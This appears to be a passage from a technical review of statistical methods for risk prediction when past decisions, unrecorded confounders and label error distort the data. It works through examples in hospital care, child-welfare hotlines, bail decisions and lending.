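The hospital needs the figures in the last row. Testing only on patients who were not enrolled gets the first figure right but the other two wrong, because few of those patients have severe records. Counting each unenrolled patient with a severe record four times gives the figures in the last row.

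Boyer and colleagues showed in a simulation how this can reverse a comparison. They predicted outcomes without treatment using an ordinary regression and one with inverse weights. The ordinary regression had a lower mean squared error than the weighted one against recorded outcomes (2.9 versus 5.5), but a higher one against the true untreated outcomes (3.6 versus 1.0). Inverse weighting of the test data recovered the errors against the true outcomes.

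They then applied the method to 4,149 people in an American study of heart disease. US guidelines recommend statins partly on the basis of a person's risk without them, but many participants started taking statins during the study. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had a slightly lower error than a model weighted to represent people who stayed off statins (0.069 against 0.072). In doubly robust estimates for a population without statins, the ordinary model had the higher error (0.090 against 0.087), but the difference was smaller than either estimate's standard error. The ordinary model also generally underestimated the risk without statins, which is better evidence against it than the difference in error.

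### Counterfactual risk at the child-welfare hotline

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied these methods to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. The decision was whether to investigate a call, and the outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. Unlike placement outside the home, this outcome exists for calls that workers screened out, so the researchers could estimate the risk of a new report if a call is not investigated. They compared an "observational" model trained on all calls with a "counterfactual" one trained only on screened-out calls. Both were random forests with over 1,000 inputs, including the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. Those ratings make ignorability more plausible than administrative records alone would.

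Which model looked better depended on the test. The observational model looked better against recorded outcomes, and the two looked equally good on screened-out calls alone. The doubly robust test favoured the counterfactual model and showed that the observational model underestimated risk. In synthetic data, where the researchers knew both potential outcomes, the doubly robust test came closest to the truth.

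That test relies on the same ignorability assumption as the counterfactual model, so it could not reveal whether the assumption failed. Coston and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with later decisions by social workers. They expected children later placed outside the home to have the highest risk, followed by families offered services, other investigated families and then those screened out. The counterfactual scores followed this order. The observational model assigned more high-risk cases to the screened-out group than to any other.

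If the county investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, it would cover 73% of the cases that led to placement using the counterfactual model, but only about 50% using the observational model. In predicting placement, the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62, while the observational model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Part of this gap may arise because a child who has left home is presumably less likely to be the subject of another report. The comparison also assumes that social workers judge risk well. Even so, a model that gives low scores to the families the agency took most seriously would be a poor guide to which calls to investigate.

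### Fairness measured on recorded outcomes

The same problem affects measures of fairness. Coston and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicts which pupils would fail an exam without a tutor. If only boys get tutoring and everyone who gets it passes, many boys rated high-risk will pass. The model then has a higher false positive rate for boys when judged against the observed results, although its predictions of results without a tutor were correct for both sexes.

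In the child-welfare data, the counterfactual model appeared poorly calibrated by race when evaluated against recorded outcomes, but well calibrated under the doubly robust test. The difference arose because the agency investigated Black families more often, which reduced their recorded risk.

Coston and colleagues prove that when two groups have equal rates on recorded outcomes, they also have equal rates on outcomes without treatment only under a restrictive balance condition. They show this for base rates, the accuracy of positive and negative predictions, and true and false positive rates. A recorded rate mixes the risks of treated and untreated people, so two groups can have equal recorded rates but different risks without treatment. The condition would hold if, among other things, treatment were unrelated to group membership among people with the same risk. The researchers consider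 this unlikely in areas such as child welfare and criminal justice.

Correcting for fairness can therefore create the disparity it is meant to remove. In the synthetic data, two groups had the same risk without treatment, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other were treated. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the original scores fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups. After a standard adjustment that equalised error rates on recorded outcomes, the average shortfall was 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the other, so the adjusted scores understated risk more in the group that had received less treatment.

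### Confounders that the deployed model cannot use

All these methods need the facts that past decisions were based on, but a deployed model may not have access to them. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) studies confounders that are in the training data but unavailable when the model runs. For example, a hotline may record its calls but lack software to analyse speech in real time. A university may leave some confounders out because it wants a model simple enough for its advisers to understand.

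These facts are Z_r in the 2023 classification. Ignorability holds given both X and Z_r but fails given X alone. Developers often drop Z_r before training, which leaves the model with confounded data. Filling in Z_r from X when the model runs doesn't help, because a guess based on X adds no information beyond X.

In the hospital example, let Z_r be a research team's notes on which patients were breathless. Half of the 400 severe patients were breathless. Without enrolment, their risk was 80%, and the risk for the other half was 40%. The average risk is still 60% and doctors still enrolled 300, but now they favoured the breathless patients.

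| | Breathless | Not breathless | All severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Enrolled | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not enrolled | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Crises among those not enrolled | 16 | 32 | 48 |

A model trained on patients who were not enrolled, using only the record, would predict 48%. With a 50% threshold, the hospital would again enrol nobody. Coston and colleagues' solution has two stages:

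1. Train a model μ₀(X, Z_r) on patients who were not enrolled, using everything recorded. It predicts 80% for breathless severe patients and 40% for the others.
2. Apply it to all patients, enrolled or not, and train a second model to predict the results from X alone. The average for severe records is 60%.

The deployed model needs only X. The first stage can be as complicated as the developer likes, even if the second stage has to be a simple formula.

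In the doubly robust version, the second model learns to predict a corrected value for each patient:

μ₀(X, Z_r) + (1 − D)(Y* − μ₀(X, Z_r)) / (1 − e(X, Z_r)).

Coston and colleagues bound the extra error from the first stage. The bound grows with the squared error of μ₀ in the plain two-stage method, and with the product of the squared errors of μ₀ and e in the doubly robust version. If both squared errors were 0.1, their product would be 0.01, so the extra error can be small even when both models are mediocre.

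In a simulation with 500 covariates, 400 of them available to the deployed model, the mean squared error was 16.6 for the standard method, 12.3 for the two-stage method and 11.1 for the doubly robust version. The standard method sometimes did best when confounding was weak and the researchers used random forests, whose estimation error outweighed the bias.

They also used more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County to predict whether a family would be offered services if workers investigated the call. Race and the allegations in the call were confounders available only for training. The estimated mean squared error fell from 0.290 with standard practice to 0.249 with the two-stage method and 0.248 with the doubly robust version, so nearly all the improvement came from using the confounders at all. Predicting 50% for every family would give an error of 0.250, which is better than the standard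 model and only barely worse than the two corrected ones.

### What remains uncorrected

If the research team had not recorded breathlessness, the hospital could not have used this method to get from 48% to 60%. It would have needed a method designed for unrecorded information. "Confounding" in the classification by Guerdan and colleagues therefore covers only recorded confounders.

Neither counterfactual risk assessment nor the method for runtime confounding corrects label error. If the hospital in the original example had cost labels instead of crises, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.3, 46% of the severe patients who were not enrolled would have high costs. Regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator would all estimate their risk as 46% instead of 60%. At the hotline, a new report depends on someone noticing a problem and calling, so even a perfect counterfactual model would miss harm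 that nobody reports. Correcting both label error and the effects of decisions requires the proxy's error rates under each decision.

### Repeated visits, free text and other hospitals

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas to patients whom doctors assess more than once, a setting the 2020 methods did not cover. British doctors use a model called QRISK to help decide who should take statins, but it can't predict how a patient's risk would change with treatment. A common solution is to fix the treatment's effect in the model at a causal estimate, for instance from clinical trials. This works at the first visit but can count part of the benefit twice at later ones. If a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130 by the next visit, the model subtracts the drug's full benefit from the patient's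 risk and also predicts a lower risk because of the lower blood pressure.

Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use the blood pressure from before treatment. To cover many possible interventions, they also model effects through risk factors such as blood pressure. This assumes that two interventions with the same effect on blood pressure have the same effect on disease through it, and that the developers know which factors influence which. They tested the models on records of 4 million people in the UK. Fixing the effects of several risk factors worsened calibration, with an average error of 0.005. Using an ordinary predictive model for the first visit and causal effects only for later changes reduced the error to 0.001.

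*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) considers a medical chatbot trained on full patient records but used by patients who describe their symptoms in a few sentences. A language model turns each training record into such a description, and a second-stage model learns to predict from that text the doubly robust estimate of the treatment's effect. The method's error was about 40% lower than that of the best method trained on text alone on data from a stroke trial, and 35% lower on intensive-care records. The outcomes were partly simulated and a language model wrote the descriptions, so the results do not show how well the method works on text written by real patients.

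A hospital may also want to use a model trained at another hospital, or to know how uncertain a prediction is. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) constructs ranges intended to contain a patient's outcome under a given treatment 90% of the time. The method uses weights to correct for past treatment decisions and for differences between the two hospitals' patients. In simulations, its ranges had close to the intended coverage, while those from a similar method that ignored runtime confounding did not at any sample size. The method also assumes that patients with the same available facts would have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals, which could be false if one hospital had better emergency care.

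Accurate risk predictions may not improve decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) compares the expected value of decisions when a person decides alone, when a person decides after seeing a recommendation, and when the recommendation is followed automatically. Its measure of value can include outcomes under decisions that were not taken, as long as each potential outcome contributes separately to the total.

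Estimating these quantities may soon take much less work. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes networks pretrained on many simulated datasets for which the causal answer is known. Such a network can estimate the effect of a decision from a new dataset in one pass, without further training. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) reports strong results for this approach but identifies "prior-induced confounding bias", an error that comes from the assumptions built into pretraining. A hospital could use such a network instead of fitting its own regression and propensity models, but it would still have to judge whether its doctors acted on facts missing from the records. If they did, the same records are compatible with different risks.

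## What can be done when decision-makers used information the model lacks?

Bail decisions are the usual example. Judges see things that the data omit, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and the data contain no outcome for the defendants whom judges detain. The methods below treat re-arrest after release as the target outcome Y*.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 defendants with identical records. Half of the defendants have a settled home. The judges learn in court which ones do, but nobody records it.

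| | Settled home | No settled home | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants before each judge | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Risk of re-arrest if released | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Lenient judge: releases | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Lenient judge: re-arrests | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Strict judge: releases | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Strict judge: re-arrests | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The judges released 110 of 200 defendants who all had the same record, and police re-arrested 36 of the 110, or 33%. The true risk across all 200 is higher, at 40%, because the detained defendants less often have a settled home. Weighting by recorded covariates can't correct the estimate, because with identical records each released defendant counts about 1.8 times and the weighted rate is still 33%. The weighting relies on ignorability, the assumption that release is unrelated to re-arrest risk among defendants with the same record. That assumption fails here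 because the judges also considered housing, which the record leaves out.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, avoid having to guess the missing outcomes. Their method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. Suppose a court wants to know how a model would perform if it released 70% of defendants. The court starts with its most lenient judge, who released 90 out of 100:

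1. Take the 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 70.
4. Count the re-arrests among those 70 and divide by all 100 cases.

If police re-arrested 14 of the 70 defendants the model would release, the model's failure rate is 14% of all 100 defendants. The court can compare this with a stricter judge who also released 70 out of 100. If police re-arrested 18 of that judge's defendants, the model did better at the same release rate.

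The method can remove people from the lenient judge's list of releases without new information, but it can't add anyone the judge detained, because nobody saw what would have happened if that person had been released.

The comparison assumes that the two judges had comparable caseloads, which is plausible if the court assigns cases at random. Judges must also release different shares of defendants, and the most lenient must release at least as large a share as the model would, so this court could not evaluate a model that would release 95%. The court can count releases and compare the recorded facts of each judge's cases, but it can't check whether the caseloads differed in ways that weren't recorded.

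Contraction also assumes the model would detain the 10 defendants whom the lenient judge detained, but a model acting alone might release some of them. Suppose 4 of the 10 are among the 70 defendants whom the model considers safest. The model would release those 4 instead of the last 4 on the contracted list. If police re-arrested 2 of the last 4, the model's other 66 releases account for 12 re-arrests. Its true failure rate is then between 12% and 16%, depending on how many of the 4 detained defendants would have been re-arrested if released.

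Contraction's 14% is one value in that range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) make the general point in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that the method returns one value from the set compatible with the data. If the judge had good reasons to detain those 4 people, the true value is probably closer to 16%. The 14% is exact only for a court in which the lenient judge detains 10 people and the model then chooses 20 more.

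Sampling error is also a problem, because contraction uses only the most lenient judge's cases. With 100 cases per judge, the difference between 14% and 18% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A court would need thousands of cases to be confident of a difference that small.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) report in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the bail studies using contraction found that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. Later researchers extended the approach to immigration detention, where release rates also vary. D'Amour (2025) reports in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since clarified and improved on the heuristics used for such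 evaluations, and demonstrated their own methods in a criminal justice setting.

Contraction takes a finished model and estimates the failure rate among the defendants it would release, although the 2023 classification by Guerdan and colleagues lists it beside methods that train a model. If developers trained the model only on released defendants, contraction may reveal the resulting errors but won't correct them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), an early paper on learning from agreement among experts, also describes contraction as model validation.

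The entry for contraction lists only one assumption, "heterogeneous acceptance rates". It omits the assumptions that judges have comparable caseloads and that at least one judge is lenient. The entry should also list confounding among the biases addressed, since Lakkaraju and colleagues designed the method for decisions that depend on unrecorded facts.

### Treating the judge as an instrument

Chen and colleagues use the differences between judges to train a model. They treat the judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. If a court assigns cases to judges by lottery, a defendant's release depends partly on which judge is drawn, and the draw is unrelated to the defendant's home.

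Write J for the judge. The method requires that:

- judges release different shares of defendants with the same record
- J is independent of Y* and of the unrecorded facts Z, given the record X
- J affects the recorded label only through the decision.

The last condition holds automatically here, because the decision and Y* together determine what the court records. The second can fail even with a lottery if judges influence what happens after release, for example when one of them orders electronic tagging.

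Chen and colleagues show that these conditions are not enough to determine the risk exactly. With one more condition, the risk for a given record is

P(Y* = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, J | X) / Cov(D, J | X),

where D is 1 for a released defendant and DY is 1 for a released defendant whom police re-arrest. With two judges, this is the number of extra re-arrests divided by the number of extra releases. In the example it gives (24 − 12)/(70 − 40) = 40%, which is correct. With more judges, the formula treats J as a number, so it makes sense to number the judges by leniency.

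The formula works here because the 30 extra defendants whom the lenient judge releases are typical: 15 have a settled home and 15 don't. Suppose the strict judge relied more heavily on whether defendants have a settled home, and released 35 who do and 5 who don't. The judge would still release 40 people, but police would re-arrest only 10 of them. The extra 30 would now include 20 people without a settled home, and the formula would give 14/30, or 47%.

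The additional condition rules this out:

Cov(Cov(D, J | X, Z), P(Y* = 1 | X, Z) | X) = 0.

The formula requires that, among defendants with the same record, how much the judges differ over a person is uncorrelated with that person's risk. Chen and colleagues prove that, given the other assumptions, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the formula to be correct. The condition holds if the record contains everything that predicts re-arrest, or if the unrecorded facts that influence judges are independent of those that influence re-arrest. It also holds if every judge adjusts the chance of release by the same amount for the same unrecorded fact, as in the first version of the example. Chen and colleagues consider the condition often implausible, and judges probably differ in how much weight they give to unrecorded facts.

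### A range instead of a single risk

Without that condition, the court can still calculate a range for the risk of re-arrest. Police re-arrested 24 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants. If none of the 30 detained defendants would have been re-arrested, the risk is 24%, and if all of them would have been, it is 54%. The strict judge's cases give a range of 12% to 72%. Since the caseloads are comparable, the true risk must lie in both ranges, so it is between 24% and 54%.

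In general, the lower limit is the largest value over all judges of

E[DY + a(1 − D) | X, J],

and the upper limit is the smallest value of the same expression with b in place of a. Here a and b are the lowest and highest risks that a detained defendant could have, which are 0 and 1 if the court knows nothing. If it knew that nobody's risk exceeded 80%, the upper limit would fall from 54% to 48%. Chen and colleagues prove that the range is tight, meaning that every value in it is compatible with the data and the assumptions.

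When a is 0 and b is 1, the width of the range is at most the share of defendants whom the most lenient judge detains. A judge who released 90% of defendants with this record would narrow it to 10 percentage points or less. Very lenient judges are therefore as useful here as in contraction. The strict judge in the example does not narrow the range.

To train a classifier, Chen and colleagues turn these estimates into labels and weights:

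1. Split the cases into batches. For each batch, use the other batches to estimate how release and re-arrest vary with the record and the judge.
2. Calculate an estimated risk or a range for every case, including those of detained defendants.
3. Label the case positive if the estimate, or the midpoint of the range, is above 50%.
4. Give the case a weight that reflects how costly a wrong label would be, and train an ordinary classifier on the weighted labels.

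When the data give only a range for each probability, assigning a positive label if the midpoint is above 50% approximately minimises the highest error rate that the data allow. The defendants in the example have a midpoint of 39%, so they get a negative label. The threshold is 50% because Chen and colleagues count both kinds of error equally. A court that considers a wrongful release worse than a needless detention, or the reverse, would have to change the procedure.

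The method was tested on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. Each application was randomly assigned to one of ten simulated loan officers, and its outcome was hidden if the officer rejected it. The officers' decisions depended on a risk score and on an "unobservable", constructed from the part of the repayment outcome that the recorded features did not predict. The simulation had two versions, and the exact formula was valid in only one of them.

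Weighting by recorded covariates did about as well as making no correction. The more the officers relied on the unobservable, the more the instrumental-variable methods improved on training on labelled cases alone, especially the method based on ranges. That method was more accurate than the exact formula even when the formula was valid. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ratio in the exact formula is hard to estimate. In the bail example, one additional re-arrest among the lenient judge's defendants would raise the exact estimate by more than 3 percentage points but move the limits of the range by only 1 point.

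The results are encouraging for the use of ranges, but the simulation assigned cases to decision-makers at random. In practice, loan officers may specialise in certain customers, and a court may send serious cases to experienced judges. The method can account for this only if the record contains the facts that determined the assignment.

### Limiting how different the missing cases can be

Many organisations have no lottery to exploit. Rambachan and colleagues instead ask how much the people with missing outcomes could differ from similar people with recorded ones. Their starting point is

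P(Y* = 1 | X) = μ₁(X) + π₀(X)δ(X).

Here μ₁ is the re-arrest rate among released defendants with record X, and π₀ is the share of all defendants with that record whom judges detained. δ is how much higher the re-arrest rate of the detained defendants would have been had they been released. The court can estimate μ₁ and π₀ from its data, but it has to choose limits for δ. Setting δ to zero assumes ignorability, and allowing every possible value gives the widest range.

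One way to choose the limits is to assume that detained defendants are at least as likely as released ones to be re-arrested, but at most twice as likely. For the two judges together, μ₁ is 33% and π₀ is 45%, so the risk is between 33% and 47%. In this example, detained defendants are in fact about 1.5 times as likely to be re-arrested, so the range contains the true risk of 40%. A court would not know this ratio, so it would have to defend its limit of two from knowledge of how judges decide.

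Random assignment or a second outcome recorded for everyone can also supply limits for δ. For example, a bank doesn't know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, but it may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that, among applicants with the same record, the two outcomes match for 90% of those who got a loan, and 20% of those who were rejected defaulted on a card. If the outcomes would also match for 90% of the rejected applicants, between 10% and 30% of them would have defaulted on the loan.

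Rambachan and colleagues develop estimators for the limits on individual risks and on measures of a model's performance, such as its mean squared error and true positive rate. They also derive the decision rule with the best worst-case result. The rule compares a weighted average of the lower and upper limits on an individual's risk with a threshold, and the weights depend on the benefits and harms of each decision. If the benefits and harms are all equal, this is the midpoint rule that Chen and colleagues use.

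Researchers applied their methods to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Unrecorded facts could matter because applicants decide whether to accept an offer and may turn it down if they have a better one elsewhere.

Suppose the bank wants to fund only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk. Its decision would change for 10.1% of all applications if it replaced predictions based on funded loans alone with upper limits on risk that allow unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. The table shows how the measured performance of a standard risk score depends on the assumption.

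| Unfunded applicants' default risk, relative to similar funded ones | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.143 | 0.637 |
| Up to 1.5 times as high | – | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| Up to 2 times as high | 0.138 to 0.182 | – |

The errors are surprisingly large. If 2.0% of loans default, predicting a 2% chance of default for every funded loan would give an error of about 0.02. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing assumptions or groups than for showing that the score predicts default well.

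Rambachan and colleagues compare income groups in this way. Assuming ignorability, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. With this "breakdown" level, a bank can judge whether a ratio of 1.69 is plausible instead of having to settle on one limit.

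Even a wide range can justify rejecting a model. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) allow any pattern of selection and ask whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier between fairness and accuracy. They measure accuracy by the rate of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by how similar the groups' selection rates are. Missing outcomes don't affect selection rates, so only accuracy is uncertain. If no possible set of missing outcomes puts the algorithm on the frontier, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They get a point estimate of the frontier only by assuming that selection depends on recorded covariates. They have not yet published an application to real data.

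### Selection into a medical dataset

Selection can also happen before anyone uses a dataset for decisions. A hospital's records cover only the people who went there, and a model trained on those records may do worse in the wider population. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) estimate how much worse it could be.

They assume that developers know how some of the variables that influenced selection, such as age and income, are distributed in the wider population. For other variables, such as disability, developers may have only the population's mean and variance. The method searches the hospital's data for variables that help explain the difference between the hospital's patients and the population. Write A for the selection variables with known distributions and B for the others. The upper limit on the model's average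 loss ℓ in the population is

E[w(A) × φ × ℓ],

averaged over the hospital's patients. The weight w(A) is the share of the population with those values of A, divided by the share among the hospital's patients. The factor φ covers the worst case for B. For each combination of model inputs and outcome, it takes the value of B that makes that combination most common and divides its frequency there by its overall frequency among hospital patients with the same A.

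Suppose a model has one yes-or-no input, and A has the same distribution in both places. Among disabled patients, the model misses an illness in 25% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5%. Among other patients, the figures are 2% and 8%. The method adds the higher rate for each kind of error, 25% and 8%, to get an upper limit of 33%. The true error rate in the population can't be above 30%, the total for disabled patients, so the limit is valid but higher than necessary.

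Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, by simulating selection from that group. The limit was at or above the true loss, allowing for a small tolerance, in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative. This comparison favours their method, because the alternatives estimate the loss itself and so will sometimes be too low. On average, the limit exceeded the true log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by only 0.06, which matters because a limit can be valid but too high to be useful.

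They also trained models on emergency patients from one hospital and used All of Us as the wider population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where they could check the result, the estimated increase in loss closely matched the true increase. The method is less reliable with small samples or strong selection, when the limit can fall below the true loss. The researchers provide diagnostic checks for both problems. They note that their estimates vary a lot and that they focused on data with few, categorical variables.

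The method applies to fewer cases than its title suggests, because the hospital must have recorded the variables in B, even if they are missing from the model and from detailed population data. If doctors admitted patients because they looked breathless and nobody wrote that down, the limit would not cover the resulting bias.

### What each method delivers

| Method | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
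| Contraction | Comparable caseloads and a lenient decision-maker | One failure rate for a finished model |
| Instrument, exact formula | Random assignment, and disagreement between decision-makers that is unrelated to risk | One risk for each kind of case, and a classifier |
| Instrument, range | Random assignment | A range of risks, and a classifier that guards against the worst case |
| Limited confounding | A defensible limit on how different the missing cases are | A range for risks and for a model's performance |
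| Upper limit for medical models | Recorded selection variables and some population data | A worst-case average loss |

A court with a lottery and many cases should probably start with the instrument-based range, because it requires no judgment about how much detained defendants differ from released ones. If that range is too wide to be useful, the court can add a limit on confounding and report how the answer changes as the limit varies. The exact formula gives a single number for each kind of case, but the court can't tell from the data whether that number is right. In the second version of the example, it is 7 percentage points too high.

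None of these methods corrects errors in the recorded label. Suppose police catch only 70% of the defendants who reoffend and never arrest anyone by mistake. The exact formula would still correctly give a 40% risk of re-arrest, but the risk of reoffending would be 40%/0.7, or 57%. That is above the instrument-based range of 24% to 54%, even though it allows for every possible outcome among the detained.

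## What happens when label error and the effects of decisions occur together?

A care programme can change a patient's bills as well as their health. A nurse who checks on an enrolled patient every week will order tests and referrals, which the hospital charges for. The cost label may therefore have different error rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients. Guerdan and colleagues looked for this difference in the public synthetic version of the care-management data. They used active chronic conditions as the target and split both costs and conditions into high and low at the 55th percentile.

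| Patients | Number | False positive rate (α) | False negative rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Guerdan and colleagues think closer supervision could explain the difference, since it would raise an enrolled patient's costs whatever their need. They also point out that enrolment wasn't random, so unmeasured confounders could be responsible. The selection rule could also explain the difference, because the programme chose patients partly by a score that predicts cost and so would have picked people with large bills even if enrolment had no effect on bills. The table is good evidence that the error rates differ between the two groups, but weaker evidence that enrolment causes the difference.

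Fewer than 1% of the patients were enrolled, so the rates for the whole population are almost the same as those for unenrolled patients. A hospital that wanted only the risk without enrolment could use either, but the whole-population rates are badly wrong for enrolled patients. An enrolled patient with a 50% chance of high need has a 75.5% chance of high costs, and correcting that figure with the whole-population rates gives a risk of 154%.

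The decision can also cause the label error. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies "disparate censorship", in which the data record untested people as negative. Suppose two groups both have a 40% risk of a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other. The recorded rates are 32% and 16%. For untested people, α is 0 and β is 1, so their labels contain no information about the disease. The paper notes that a model trained only on tested people could estimate the true risk, but may not correct for the labelling bias.

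### Four estimates of the same risk

Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients has only cost labels, and its doctors enrolled 300 of the 400 patients with severe records. As before, enrolment cuts a severe patient's risk of a crisis from 60% to 20%. The error rates are α₀ = 0.1 and β₀ = 0.3 for unenrolled patients, and α₁ = 0.3 and β₁ = 0.1 for enrolled patients.

| | Severe, enrolled | Severe, not enrolled | Mild, not enrolled |
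|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Crises | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Crises with high cost | 54 | 42 | 42 |
| High cost without a crisis | 72 | 4 | 54 |
| Share with high cost | 42% | 46% | 16% |

The hospital wants to know a severe patient's risk without enrolment, which is 60%. It could estimate this in four ways:

- **No correction.** Of the 400 severe patients, 126 + 46 = 172 had high costs, which gives 43%.
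- **Correcting only the label.** The risk is (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 20% for enrolled patients and (0.46 − 0.1)/0.6 = 60% for the others. The average over all severe patients is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%.
- **Correcting only for treatment.** Of the 100 severe patients who were not enrolled, 46 had high costs, which gives 46%.
- **Correcting both.** The hospital takes the 46% from patients who were not enrolled and applies their error rates: (0.46 − 0.1)/0.6 = 60%.

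Correcting only the label gives a worse answer than correcting nothing. The extra bills of enrolled patients had partly offset the effect of the crises that the programme prevented. The label correction removes those bills without accounting for the prevented crises. With a 50% threshold for enrolment, the hospital would enrol severe patients only if it made both corrections.

The label-only calculation also favors the method, because it uses the correct error rates for each decision. A hospital that audited a random sample of all its patients would find a single pair of rates, α = 0.16 and β = 0.23. Applying this pair to everyone gives risks of about 45% for severe records and 0.2% for mild ones. Even if the error rates for each decision are the same for all records, the rates after pooling the decisions differ between severe and mild records, because doctors enrolled only severe patients.

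The same labels make the programme look almost useless. Among severe patients, 42% had high costs with enrolment and 46% without it, a difference of 4 percentage points, whereas the true benefit is 40 points.

### The re-weighted surrogate loss

With two kinds of record, the hospital can do this by hand. For detailed records, Guerdan and colleagues train a model for one decision d, such as "not enrolled", by minimising

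R(f) = E[w(X) ℓ̃_d(f(X), Y) | D = d], where w(X) = P(D = d) / P(D = d | X).

Here f is the model, and ℓ̃_d is the surrogate loss of Natarajan and colleagues, calculated with the error rates for decision d. The average covers only people who received that decision, and the weight w(X) makes them resemble the whole population, as in inverse weighting.

In the example, 70% of all patients were not enrolled, including 25% of severe patients and all mild ones. The weights are therefore 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for severe patients and 0.7/1 = 0.7 for mild ones. The 100 severe patients who were not enrolled then count as 280 and the 600 mild ones as 420, which restores the original proportions of 40% severe and 60% mild.

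The paper's theorem states that, for any model f,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y*_d)].

The right side is the loss the model would have on true outcomes if everyone had received decision d. Nobody can calculate it directly, but the left side can be calculated from only the recorded data, the error rates and the probability of each decision. The theorem assumes consistency, ignorability and positivity, and that the proxy's error rates, given the decision, are the same for every kind of record.

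Consistency and ignorability must hold for the proxy as well as the target, which is a stricter requirement than usual. Suppose doctors favoured patients with generous insurance, and this insurance raised bills without affecting health but was missing from the record. The doctors' choices would then be unrelated to crises, but the method would still fail because those choices would be related to bills.

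The two sides are equal on average when the error rates and weights are correct. The theorem doesn't give the number of patients a hospital needs. Guerdan and colleagues split the cases into three parts and use one to estimate the error rates, one for the weights and one for the prediction model. They can then rotate the roles of the parts so that no data are wasted.

This method addresses measurement error, intervention effects and selection that depends on the record, a combination missing from the classification in *Ground(less) Truth*. Its measurement model, F_m, constructs the outcome under one decision from X, D and Y, and its prediction model, F_p, uses only X.

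### Finding the error rates with anchors

For a given decision, the share of patients with a positive label rises in a straight line with their true risk. The line starts at α when the risk is zero and ends at 1 − β when the risk is 100%. Two points determine a line, so a hospital can find both error rates if it knows the true risk at two points where it can also estimate the label rate. Guerdan and colleagues call such knowledge an anchor assumption, and they describe three kinds:

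- A **min anchor** assumes that some patients have no risk under the decision. The lowest label rate is then α.
- A **max anchor** assumes that some patients are certain to have the outcome. The highest label rate is then 1 − β.
- A **base-rate anchor** uses the average true risk under the decision, perhaps from an earlier study of undiagnosed disease. It corresponds to the average label rate.

A hospital may also know α or β directly. That makes five pieces of knowledge, and eight of the ten pairs identify the error rates. The min anchor with a known α and the max anchor with a known β do not, because each pair gives the same point on the line twice. The min and max anchors together are the weak separability assumption from research on label noise.

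The hospital needs a base rate that gives the share of patients who would have a crisis if nobody were enrolled, but published rates usually reflect the care that patients received. It must also average the predicted label rate over all 1,000 patients, which gives 28%, rather than use the raw rate of 20% among the 700 who were not enrolled. If it matched the 20% to the 30% base rate, with the correct α, it would put the risk for severe records at 105%.

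The table applies five of the pairs to the example. The lowest true risk without enrolment is 10% and the highest is 60%, so the min and max anchors are both false.

| Knowledge used | Estimated α₀ | Estimated β₀ | Risk, severe record | Risk, mild record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known α and base rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60% | 10% |
| Known α and max anchor | 0.10 | 0.54 | 100% | 17% |
| Min anchor and base rate | 0.16 | 0.44 | 75% | 0% |
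| Min and max anchors | 0.16 | 0.54 | 100% | 0% |
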